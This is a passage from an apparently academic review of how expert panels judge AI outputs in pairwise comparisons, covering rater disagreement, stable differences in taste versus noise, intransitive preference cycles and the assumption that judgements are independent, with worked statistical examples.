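To find out why the designers disagreed, Peng and colleagues went back to 106 pairs on which the panel had split 10 to 10 or 11 to 9. Thirteen of the designers wrote reasons for their choices on all 106, and GPT-5 sorted the reasons into themes.

Some designers wanted a calm screen with a short list of options, while others preferred a denser one that showed more plans or ways to get help at once. Similarly, on a camera screen, some wanted one clear button to take the picture and others wanted the modes and filters in view. They also disagreed about colour. Some found light, neutral screens legible and trustworthy, while others found darker or more saturated ones premium. Some thought large photographs and gradients added warmth, while others thought they distracted from the task.

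These reasons do not prove that the designers have settled tastes, because a designer who picked the dark screen almost at random can still explain the choice afterwards. GPT-5 also grouped the reasons separately for each pair, which does not show whether a designer who defends a dark login page would defend a dark payment page too. The instructions told designers to choose by their "personal preferences", and they might have agreed more if asked which screen would serve its users better.

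### Predicting one designer's choices

If a designer has stable taste, their choices on some screens should help predict their choices on others, beyond what the whole panel's choices predict. Peng and colleagues tested this with UIClip, a program that scores how well designed a screenshot looks. They trained one copy per designer on 360 of that designer's labels, and another copy on the labels of all 20 designers. They then tested each copy on 120 pairs per designer, with screens not used in training.

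| Training labels | Right winner | Right winner and strength |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond UIClip's original training | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| 360 from the designer being predicted | 60.2% | 34.4% |
| 360 from the whole panel | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| 7,200 from the whole panel | 57.5% | 41.2% |

The personal copies predicted winners better than the pooled one, though each was trained on a twentieth of the data. If 12 designers prefer the dark version of a screen and 8 prefer the light one, the pooled copy can learn at most a mild preference for dark, which it applies to all 20. A copy trained on the labels of one of the eight can learn that this designer likes light screens.

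However, the gain is only 2.7 percentage points, or about 65 of the 2,400 test choices. Four language models also did slightly better, by 0.4 to 1.4 points, when given eight of a designer's own past choices than when given the panel's average choices, so all the results are at least in the same direction. The pooled copy was better at predicting the strength of a preference as well as its direction. That is less impressive than it looks, because three quarters of the labels were mild, and a program that picked winners equally well but never answered "much better" would have scored about 43%.

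None of these programs predicts designers' judgements well. Copying a randomly chosen colleague's answer would be right 62.4% of the time, although that requires a colleague who has already judged the pair. UIClip evidently misses much of what designers have in common, so its results are some evidence that stable differences exist but a poor measure of their size.

### Noise and stable differences

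Two designers may disagree because both are unsure, or because each is sure of a different answer. Disagreement from uncertainty is noise, and it could change if the same people judged the same pair again. Disagreement from heterogeneity would remain, because it comes from stable differences in what people count as better.

In each of these invented panels, 75% of choices go to screen A. As in the earlier example of a 70% preference, only repeated judgements by the same experts show how much they disagree with one another and how much each is inconsistent.

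| Panel | Two designers agree | One designer repeats a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with 75% probability | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Three quarters choose A with 90% probability, the rest with 30% | 62.5% | 76% |
| Three quarters always choose A, the rest always B | 62.5% | 100% |

All three panels would look the same in a study like *DesignPref*. They differ only in how often people agree with themselves, and the gap between the two columns measures heterogeneity directly:

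agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p

Here p is a rater's own probability of choosing A, and the variance is of p across raters. The variance is zero in the top row, where all the disagreement is noise.

Researchers who show pairs twice need to leave time between showings and swap the sides. Otherwise a rater who remembers the earlier answer, or who habitually picks the left-hand screen, will seem to have a firm opinion. Peng and colleagues did not collect blind repeats, but they acknowledge that designers' own uncertainty may have contributed strongly to the disagreement, and they noticed designers changing their answers while deciding.

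Records that link every choice to a named or numbered rater offer another way to separate taste from noise, because a rater's taste carries over from one comparison to the next and noise does not. If designer 7 chooses the darker screen in 40 of 45 pairs on which raters disagree, chance is unlikely to explain it. Mixture models, which sort raters into groups and fit a scale for each, rely on such records. This information cannot be recovered from a table that contains only each item's total wins.

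Asking experts how strongly they prefer one output is of limited help in explaining their disagreements, because they use the rating scale differently. One designer rated one of the two outputs "much better" in 0.2% of judgements, and another did so in 94%. Strong verdicts on both sides of a pair therefore may not reflect conflicting tastes, and mild ones may not reflect a close call.

### Researchers and designers at Apple

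The way experts express a preference may also affect how far others agree with it. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, asked 21 designers at Apple to rank two generated web pages, comment on a page, mark the places that needed work, or edit the page in design software. Each response yielded a pair of pages with a supposed winner. Six members of the research team, all specialists in how people use computers, then judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which page was supposed to win.

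| What the designer did | What the researcher compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked two pages | The same two pages | 49.2% |
| Wrote comments | The original and a language model's revision | 57.3% |
| Sketched marks with comments | The original and a language model's revision | 63.6% |
| Edited the page | The original and the designer's version | 76.1% |

These figures compare researchers with designers, so they don't measure how far designers disagree with one another. They rest on only 695 judgements. If each row accounts for a quarter of those, its margin of error is about ±7 points.

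Wu and colleagues take the rise in agreement from 49.2% to 76.1% as a sign that designers give clearer information when they have more control. But the pairs also became easier to judge. The ranked pages came from the 8 of 32 versions that UIClip scored highest, so the obvious failures had already been removed. Each edited page, by contrast, was compared with its own earlier version after a professional had spent three or four minutes fixing its faults. Almost any two people with some sense of design should agree more often on which of those is better. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask other designers only to rank the before-and-after pairs.

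Agreement of 49.2% does not show that the raters chose at random, because two people with firm but unrelated tastes would also agree about half the time. Apple could have learned a good deal about each designer from the rankings and still been unable to use them to predict what a researcher would like. In a later test, the judges were again six members of the research team, and they rated pages from models trained on the sketches or edits above pages from models trained on the far more numerous rankings. That result therefore favours the kinds of feedback with which researchers had already agreed.

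### Experts with a detailed brief

Experts agree more when the work has a specification. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built for OpenAI from the work of 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and property sales. A professional writes a request based on real work, often with reference files, and supplies a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck. AI models attempt the same task. Other professionals in that occupation then compare the unlabelled results, spending over an hour on each comparison on average.

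Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a score H, which is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 for the human's work and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work,

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. In this figure, a pair counts as half an agreement if one grader prefers the model and the other calls a tie.

This figure is not directly comparable with the designers' 62.4%, partly because of ties and partly because some of the models lost most of their comparisons, which raises the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o beat the human professional only 12.5% of the time, and two graders who picked it at random at that rate would agree on about 78% of cases, ignoring ties. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, they would agree on 52%. Patwardhan and colleagues did find that agreement was highest for the weaker models, which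 they attribute to outputs that are easier to tell apart and less likely to win. They report no chance-corrected figure because, they say, the usual statistics suit their three-point scores less well, though Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores.

The task design probably also helps experts agree. Graders considered 89% of the requests well specified, and the most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the model had not fully followed instructions. Accountants with different tastes in layout can still agree that a required spreadsheet is missing. However, when additional experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the human's, 23% of their ratings put the model's version ahead.

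A written rubric can narrow the question further. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) is a set of 1,331 pairs of legal answers with preferred answers marked. People judged 5% of the pairs again without seeing earlier verdicts, and agreement was around 80%. That sample is only about 67 pairs, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points, and the pairs had already passed a round of human verification. A rubric can also raise agreement by telling everyone to ignore the qualities on which they differ, so the 80% figure measures how consistently people apply the rubric, not how far lawyers share a view of good work.

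Guha's *LegalBench2* takes the opposite approach and treats disagreement as part of what needs measuring. It describes legal quality as continuous, because answers are seldom simply right or wrong, and as contested, because experts may reasonably differ over which answer is better. The benchmark covers contracts, litigation, arbitration, legal aid and other work, and ranks systems by the pairwise preferences of several attorneys. One use Guha proposes is a separate leaderboard for each attorney. A law firm could then choose a system that suits the partner who will sign the documents, whereas an average might favour one that partner dislikes.

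### Weak agreement and a steady leaderboard

The average of many experts' judgements can be very stable even when the experts agree little with one another. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 105 active computer science researchers to compare research proposals written by 24 AI systems. Fourteen of the systems were language models and ten were agents, which are programs that take a model through several rounds of drafting and criticism. For each topic, every system worked from the same titles and abstracts of earlier papers. An expert in the field then read two proposals and chose one of them, a tie or "both bad", which the researchers treated as another kind of tie.

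At least two experts judged each of 3,888 pairs, and they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Yet when Chen and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard 200 times, each time with a random half of the experts, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full leaderboard.

The two figures are compatible because agreement is measured on single pairs, while the leaderboard averages over many. Suppose every expert prefers the better system's proposal 60% of the time. Two experts will then agree on only 52% of pairs, but over 500 comparisons the better system's win rate will almost always fall between 56% and 64%. Pooling judgements had the same effect for the lawyers who judged texts of three quality levels.

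Each system in Ideation Arena took part in 434 to 643 comparisons, and the ratings ranged widely, from 675 to 1294. At those ratings, the lowest-rated system would win about 13% of comparisons with an average system, and the highest-rated about 84%. Using a random half of the experts leaves about 250 comparisons per system, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. An error of that size could swap neighbours such as Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose ratings differ by half a point, but it would not move the top system to the bottom.

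The weak agreement is close to what the ratings predict. If two experts chose independently, with the win probabilities that the ratings imply and one tie in ten, they would give the same verdict on about 55% of randomly matched pairs, barely below the observed 56.8%. By this rough calculation, the experts shared a sense of which systems are generally stronger but agreed on little beyond that when judging particular proposals.

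The correlation of 0.980 also somewhat overstates agreement, because Chen and colleagues compare each half of the panel with the full panel, which includes that half. If the correlation between two separate halves is r, the correlation between one half and the whole is about √((1 + r)/2), so 0.980 corresponds to an r of 0.92, which is still high.

When a panel is small, weak agreement can leave the ranking uncertain. In trial runs with four biologists and four physicists, each of whom judged about 50 pairs, agreement averaged 53.9% among the biologists and 55.6% among the physicists, similar to the level in computer science. GPT-5.1 ranked first of four systems in both fields, but the 95% interval for its rating among the biologists ran from 1124 to 1367 and overlapped widely with the second-place system's interval.

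### An alpha that does not fit

Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for overall quality, which would normally indicate fairly good agreement. It is hard to reconcile with 56.8%. Experts chose A in 44.4% of judgements, B in 45.0% and a tie in 10.6%, so two random verdicts would match 41.1% of the time. Alpha should therefore be

1 − (1 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.411) = 0.27

The 56.8% seems more likely to count only exact matches than to count a tie against a win as half an agreement, as *GDPval* does. Chen and colleagues mention treating ties as half votes, but the gaps between their systems would then be enough to produce about 64% agreement. If the 56.8% does include half agreements, chance agreement is 50.6% and alpha falls to 0.13.

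Other versions of alpha penalise a near miss less than a complete reversal. The version for numerical scores could reach at most about 0.39, and only if no two experts ever called a tie on the same pair. An alpha of 0.61 on the ordinary version would require agreement of about 77%. Chen and colleagues give no formula and do not explain the discrepancy. Until they do, the 56.8% is the safer figure.

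### When the average describes nobody

A leaderboard can keep nearly the same order across random halves of an expert panel even if no individual expert holds that order. Suppose that half the 105 researchers care most about novelty and choose system X over system Y 80% of the time, while the other half care most about feasibility and choose X 30% of the time. The pooled win rate is 55%. Random halves of the panel will contain the two camps in similar proportions, so differences in the mix will typically shift that rate by only 2 or 3 points. X will usually stay ahead, although nobody on the panel prefers it 55% of the time. With more systems and more camps, a majority can even prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

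A panel of four from the same population would be much less predictable. One in eight such panels would consist entirely of one camp and put X's win rate near 80% or 30%.

Some results in *Ideation Arena* suggest that camps of this kind would not matter much. The experts also judged novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity separately, and the ratings on all these questions correlated above 0.95 with one another. Researchers who care most about novelty might therefore rank the systems much like those who care most about feasibility. However, each expert answered all the questions about a pair together, so a good general impression may have carried over from one answer to the next. The ranking changes more after a statistical adjustment for the length of the proposals, when its correlation with the original order is 0.84. An expert who gives no credit for length might therefore rank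 the systems noticeably differently, even if the average ranking is steady.

*Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of experts who do not share a scale. It presents a program that simulates witnesses so that lawyers can practise depositions, in which witnesses are questioned under oath before a trial. Three lawyers read pairs of short exchanges, one from a real deposition and one simulated, and judged which was more plausible as real testimony.

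| Lawyer | Chose real | Chose simulated | Tie or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Senior litigator | 29% | 33% | 39% |
| Senior arbitration counsel | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The associate and the arbitration counsel judged the same 50 pairs, so the material cannot explain the difference between them, which is far too large to be chance. The counsel had an engineering background and had helped to develop deposition simulations. Familiarity with generated text probably mattered more than legal seniority, as with the frequent users of language models who could spot AI-written articles. Pooled, the three lawyers chose the real testimony in 46% of cases, but that rate is not representative of any of them. Vetticaden and colleagues sensibly report each lawyer separately, although they still say in their abstract that attorneys did not systematically prefer either kind of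 testimony.

Averages can also describe a panel fairly well. In the study of contract law answers, all sixteen professors preferred the AI systems' answers to their colleagues'. Salinas and colleagues also asked whether the professors agreed on more than that general preference. If Gemini wins a proportion w of its comparisons and the professors' preferences are otherwise unrelated, two professors will agree with probability w² + (1 − w)². For hypothetical cases, Gemini won 74% of comparisons, which gives a baseline of about 62%, and the observed agreement was about 65%. For questions of legal policy, agreement was about 77%, and the baseline is at most 65% if Gemini's win rate was in the same range as for the other types of question. The professors seem to have shared a standard for policy answers, but the evidence that they shared one for hypothetical cases is much weaker than the general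 claim of a shared professional standard implies.

### Crowds disagree too

None of these results shows that experts disagree more than other people. Thurstone's students were not criminologists, and 75.4% of them thought forgery worse than bootlegging. Two students drawn at random would therefore agree on that pair about 63% of the time, almost exactly the designers' average of 62.4%. The match is a coincidence, since the students were judging crimes and this was only one of 171 pairs, but it shows that agreement this low is not peculiar to experts.

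To compare experts with a crowd properly, researchers would have to give both groups the same pairs and the same question. Peng and colleagues did not show their screens to a crowd, and the Apple study, *GDPval* and *Ideation Arena* have no crowd comparison either, so there is no matching crowd figure. Training could reduce disagreement by teaching people what to look for, or increase it by giving them more developed tastes. A crowd may seem to agree more simply because researchers seldom look at its members individually. The people who voted on the yellow giraffe and its companion images each cast too few votes to reveal much about their tastes, whereas each of the 20 designers cast 600.

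## Transitivity: when no single order fits the choices

Experts who disagree with one another may each have a clear order, but their pooled choices can still show a majority preferring scan A to scan B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle of three items is called a circular triad. No scale values can reproduce it, because A's value would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

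Circular triads can come from chance, from how a single rater weighs features, or from pooling raters who are each consistent on their own. More votes will move the win rates towards an order or an even split if the cycle comes from chance, but they won't remove a cycle that has either of the other two causes.

### What the scaling models require

Raters sometimes change their minds, so the models need a version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Then

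weak stochastic transitivity: P(A beats C) ≥ ½

strong stochastic transitivity: P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

If A beats B in 70% of trials and B beats C in 80%, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C in at least 50% of trials, while strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%.

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V both imply strong transitivity. They set the probability that A beats B to F(s_A − s_B), where F rises with the difference in scores and equals ½ when the difference is zero. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, neither difference is negative. The difference between A and C is the sum of the two, so it is at least as large as either, and A's predicted win rate against C is at least as high as the other two win rates. Both models also use those two rates to predict an exact rate for A against C. In this example Bradley-Terry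 predicts 90% and Case V predicts 91%, so an observed rate of 82% would satisfy strong transitivity but fit neither model.

Thurstone's full law, which lets some items be more ambiguous than others, guarantees only the weak form. Suppose A, B and C have scale values of 1.2, 1 and 0. Impressions of A have a spread of 2, those of B and C each have a spread of 0.5, and the impressions are uncorrelated. A then beats B in 54% of trials and B beats C in 92%, but A beats C in only 72%, so strong transitivity fails even though a single order fits the choices.

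### Cycles from chance

If a rater compares three equally good items in pairs and picks each winner at random, two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so a circular triad appears one time in four. If the rater can also call a tie, and all three answers are equally likely, only 13 of the 27 possible outcomes are transitive (48%). *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) uses that 48% as the chance level for measuring a rater's consistency. Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for choices without ties, because random choices are then already transitive 75% of the time.

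Real differences between items make chance cycles rarer. The table assumes that Bradley-Terry holds exactly, that the three items are evenly spaced, and that a rater judges each pair once.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 84% | 15% |
| 80% | 94% | 8% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

A cycle rate therefore means little unless we know how close the items were in quality. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judged long answers to questions. A judge that followed Bradley-Terry perfectly could have produced any of these rates if the answers were similar enough in quality.

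Cycles among close items also do little harm to a ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six language models compared school texts and student essays that people had already rated. A model's consistency on pairs that were far apart predicted how well its ranking matched the human one, with a correlation of 0.90 across twelve combinations of model and text collection. The model's overall rate of intransitivity was a weaker predictor (−0.61), and that correlation could be due to chance.

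Brocai and Becker showed each pair in both orders and counted the pair as a tie if the verdict reversed. This removed almost all strict cycles, probably because most of the nearly random verdicts had become ties. In most of the remaining violations, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. A judge can reasonably answer this way, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

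Ties also make people's choices less transitive. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich asked crowd workers which of two web documents was more relevant to a search query. They took the majority answer from at least three workers per pair. Without a tie option, the majority's choices were transitive in 96% of triads. With a tie option, they were transitive in 75% of triads overall and in 32% of those with two or more ties.

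### Cycles from one rater's rule

Suppose an expert judging which of two synthetic scans looks more real cares most about anatomy. If the scans' anatomy scores differ by one point or less, the expert ignores the difference and decides on texture.

| Scan | Anatomy | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

A and B differ by one point in anatomy, so A wins on texture. B beats C for the same reason. But A and C differ by two points, so C wins on anatomy. The expert has applied one rule correctly all three times. Repeating the pairs would expose an inconsistent rater, but this expert would make the same choices again.

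The psychologist Amos Tversky described rules of this kind in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). They are a sensible way to deal with small differences that may not be real, but two differences that are each small enough to ignore can add up to one that is too large to ignore.

Amidei gives a looser example of a rater who picks some sentences for their grammar and others for their fluency. He does not consider the resulting cycle a true inconsistency, and he thinks transitivity is a less suitable check for a question as general as "overall quality". "Which looks more real?" is similarly general, since a scan can look wrong in its anatomy, texture or noise.

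Psychologists dispute how often people follow such rules. A rater who switches between several consistent orders from day to day can produce similar win rates. One way to distinguish the two is to add the rates at which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Any single order can agree with at most two of these results, so switching between orders cannot raise the sum above 2. For the expert in the example, the sum is 3. Occasional slips can lift the sum slightly above 2, so only a sum clearly above 2 is evidence of a rule.

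### Cycles from consistent experts

A panel can produce a cycle even if none of its members does. Here three experts each hold a firm order.

| Expert | Order, best first | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | No order fits | A | B | C |

The panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation of such cycles to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet formalized it in 1785, and it is now called the voting paradox.

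When all three pairs are judged equally often, each scan wins three of its six comparisons. Bradley-Terry therefore gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, but the true rates are 67% and 33%. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the experts could not tell the scans apart, although each expert has a definite favourite.

Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, divide any set of preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part. This panel's preferences are entirely cyclic, so scores cannot represent any of them.

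### How a missing pair picks the winner

The error is worse if the researcher leaves out a pair. Suppose nobody compares A with C, and the data show odds of two to one for A over B and for B over C. Bradley-Terry multiplies these odds and predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, when A would actually win 33% of the time.

| Pair left out | Fitted order | Prediction for that pair | True rate |
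|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A wins 80% | 33% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B wins 80% | 33% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C wins 80% | 33% |

Any of the three scans can rank first, depending on which pair the researcher omits, and each time the model fits the other two pairs perfectly.

Adding a few comparisons of the neglected pair does not solve the problem. If the panel judges A against B and B against C 30 times each, but A against C only 6 times, the fitted model still puts A first because the 60 other comparisons outweigh those 6. It predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, although C won four of the six direct comparisons.

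A test of fit can find a cycle in paired comparison data only if the compared pairs form a closed loop. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests have no power when the pairs form a tree, which connects the items without a loop. The smallest example is comparing A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The same problem arises when each new generator is compared with only one established generator.

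Some studies of experts omit pairs to save time. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, five radiologists and a resident compared abdominal CT scans in two sets of 50. Comparing every pair would have taken 1,225 judgements per set, so the researchers used a sorting algorithm to minimise the number. Once a radiologist has preferred A to B and B to C, a sorting algorithm can infer a preference for A over C and skip that pair.

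The radiologists agreed with each other more when they used this method than when they used a five-point scale. For the set with larger differences in quality, the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of agreement, rose from 0.665 with the scale to 0.785 with comparisons. That supports using comparisons instead of ratings. But an algorithm that assumes transitivity produces a complete ranking even when a radiologist's preferences are intransitive, so the rankings are not evidence that a single order fitted those preferences.

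### Counting circular triads

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the standard test in 1940. It requires one rater's choices on every pair of n items, without ties. If item i wins s_i of its comparisons, then

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The first term is the number of possible triads. In a triad that is not circular, exactly one item beats both others. An item with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of items it has beaten. Subtracting these triads for every item leaves the circular ones. For example, if four app screens have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, there is 4 − 3 = 1 circular triad, formed by the three screens that lost to the winner.

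Kendall and Babington Smith divided the number of circular triads by the largest possible number and subtracted the result from 1 to get a coefficient of consistency. For n items, the largest possible number is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as a check on AI judges that takes little work.

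A rater who chooses by coin flip still gets a coefficient above zero on average. Coin flips make a quarter of triads circular on average, which gives a mean coefficient of 0.5 with four items and 0.21 with 12. With four items, such a rater gets a perfect coefficient in 24 of the 64 equally likely outcomes. One small set therefore cannot show whether a rater is consistent, but many sets can. In the app-screen study in *DesignPref*, each designer judged every pair in 100 sets of four, which gives 400 triads per designer to check for circularity.

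Researchers sometimes use the number of circular triads to screen raters. *Value Propositions of Public Adult Hearing Rehabilitation in Denmark* considered two criteria for keeping a respondent: doing better than chance on Kendall and Babington Smith's test, or having no more than 30% of the possible circular triads. This screening will remove careless raters, but it may also remove an expert who follows a rule like Tversky's, and it will keep someone who always picks the brighter image.

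*Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the method to count inconsistent triads that contain ties. With four items, allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent triads from two to four, which is all of the triads.

If a rater has judged only some pairs, the researcher can calculate the share of circular triads among those whose three pairs were all judged. Pokharel and colleagues show that this is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triads when the researcher chose the pairs at random. But if a rater judges 40% of the pairs, only about 6% of triads will be complete.

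Counting separately for each rater, and then for the panel's majority, helps to identify where a cycle came from.

| Source | One rater's choices | When the same raters repeat the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Some circular triads, mostly among close items | Different triads are circular |
| A rater's rule | Some circular triads | The same triads are circular |
| Pooling consistent raters | No circular triads | The majority's cycle returns |

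A rater with no circular triads can still be unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that answers every comparison from a randomly chosen order. It never produces a cycle, but it gives a new ranking each time it runs. They tested three language models on decisions about who should get housing or emergency care first. Llama had the fewest cycles in all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs.

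### Testing strong transitivity against noise

Kendall and Babington Smith's count uses only the winner of each pair. When raters judge each pair repeatedly, a researcher can also use the win rates to find patterns that violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues ran such a test on seven language models, so the results are not evidence about human experts, but the procedure would work for people too. The models answered four kinds of question: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each kind of question had 50 items, and each model judged all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

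For each item, Chawla and colleagues calculated the average win rate against all the others and used it to put every triad in order. If A ranks highest and C lowest, the violation is

shortfall = larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C), minus P(A beats C)

or zero if that is negative. With rates of 70%, 80% and 60%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. They averaged it over all triads.

Observed win rates can violate strong transitivity by chance even when the true rates satisfy it. For three equally good items, this happens about three times in four. A quarter of such triads are circular. In the rest, where A beats B and both beat C, strong transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be the highest of the three, which occurs by chance only one time in three.

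The test therefore needs a model of the noise. Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a probability of winning. The curve could have any shape that never fell and gave 50% for a gap of zero. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve, each with the same number of comparisons per pair as the real data, and checked how often the simulated shortfall was at least as large as the observed one.

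Even when the wording and order of presentation were fixed, the observed shortfall exceeded the simulated average for every model and task. In one triad, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Cycles also appeared in questions with a correct answer. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, 13.8% of the triads of cities that included Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall.

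The typical violation exceeded noise by between 0.02 and 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model and task. With so many judgements, even the smallest excess was statistically significant, although it would make no practical difference to a ranking.

Failing the test also doesn't rule out a single order. The test assumes that noise affects all items alike, so the ambiguous item A described earlier would fail it despite having a clear place on the scale. Chawla and colleagues think each model mixes several orders, but acknowledge they can't fully distinguish this from noise that is correlated between items.

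Singh and Davidov's 2026 test squares the difference between each pair's observed result and the result that the scores imply, weights it by the number of times the pair was compared, and sums the results over all pairs. It is mainly for judgements of how much better one item is than the other, though they discuss an extension to judgements that record only which item won. In their simulations, it detected cycles much more often than Kendall and Babington Smith's test, and it also found persistent cycles among professional basketball teams in the US.

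A small expert panel provides far less data than a language model. If ten experts each judge a pair once, the win rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Averaging over many triads reduces this noise, but a violation in any one triad would have to be very large to be distinguishable from it.

### Measured cycles among experts

The best measurement from trained raters comes from web search. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, asked six Microsoft employees with experience of judging search results which of two web pages was more relevant to a query. There were 51 queries, with about 12 pages each, and no ties. Transitivity held in over 99% of triads on average, and in at least 98% for every assessor.

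When one assessor preferred a page, another agreed only about 76% of the time. If these disagreements had come from noise around a shared scale, assessors would have contradicted themselves too. About 7% of each assessor's triads would have been circular, by a rough Bradley-Terry calculation for 12 evenly spaced pages. The observed rate was around 1%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between individually consistent assessors.

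The procedure probably helped the assessors choose consistently. After each choice, the preferred page stayed on the screen and was compared with the next page in the list, so the assessors could remember what they had liked about it. They could also mark a page as bad, which removed it from later comparisons. A design that presented the pairs in random order might have produced more cycles.

There appears to be no published count of circular triads among expert raters of generated outputs. Some medical imaging studies have data suitable for such a count. In *Combined influence of quantum iterative reconstruction level and kernel sharpness*, six raters with one to eight years of experience compared 12 versions of a CT image of the leg, made with different software settings. They judged all 66 pairs for each of ten legs, which gives 2,200 triads per rater. The researchers assessed agreement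 between raters with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which does not measure cycles.

Other expert studies compare too few systems to test transitivity. In *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026), five microscopists chose between images cleaned up by two programs, but a cycle requires at least three.

### Are experts less transitive than crowds?

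Expertise could raise or lower the number of cycles. Experts may notice more features, which gives them more opportunities to switch between them, but they may also see small differences more easily. An expert who separates neighbouring items 90% of the time will produce far fewer chance cycles than a novice who manages 70%, as the Bradley-Terry table shows.

The available figures do not support the claim that experts are less transitive than crowd raters, though none comes from a proper test of it. The Microsoft assessors were transitive in over 99% of triads, and Hui and Berberich's crowd in 96%. But the Microsoft figure is for individual assessors, while the crowd figure is for majority judgements, often by different people for each pair. The two studies also used different documents.

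People without special training also usually make transitive choices. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 8% of triads were intransitive when people ordered motives, and 2.6% when they ordered ages, heights and weights. Those quantities have an unambiguous order, so the second figure gives an idea of how often people make mistakes. Students in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* averaged 4%. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 participants had no cycles.

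A small pilot study, *Best-worst scaling preferences among patients with well-controlled epilepsy*, compared physicians with laypeople. The physicians gave no inconsistent answers, while 12 of 31 patients gave at least one. These inconsistencies were not cycles. In most of them, patients treated a three-month driving ban as worse than a six-month one, possibly because they misread the task.

Majority cycles also depend on the number of voters. Suppose each voter holds one of the six possible orders of three items, and all six are equally likely. Three voters can then hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of orders. A cycle requires the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, or their three reverses, one per voter. Each set can be distributed in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. For a very large group the probability is

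¼ − (3/2π) arcsin(⅓) = 8.8%

On this calculation, a panel of three experts is less likely than a crowd to have a majority cycle. That removes one reason to think expert panels are inherently prone to cycles, but the comparison holds only when the population has no common order. Suppose instead that half the population holds the order ABC and a tenth holds each of the other five possible orders. In a large crowd, the preferences for A over B, B over C and A over C will then each have about 70% support, so a cycle will almost never occur. Three people drawn from the same population will have a cycle 3.6% of the time.

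## Independence: how much information a small panel holds

A small expert panel can produce many judgements. In *MedSonor* (2026), which compares language models that work with clinical audio, six physicians each completed 120 comparisons, or 720 in total. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models treat all 720 as independent.

The assumption of independence fails in two ways. One physician's 120 judgements resemble one another because the same person made them all. Judgements by different physicians also resemble one another, because physicians share training, guidelines and blind spots. Recruiting more physicians reduces the influence of any one person's habits, but it does little to correct a mistake that the whole profession makes.

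### One rater, many judgements

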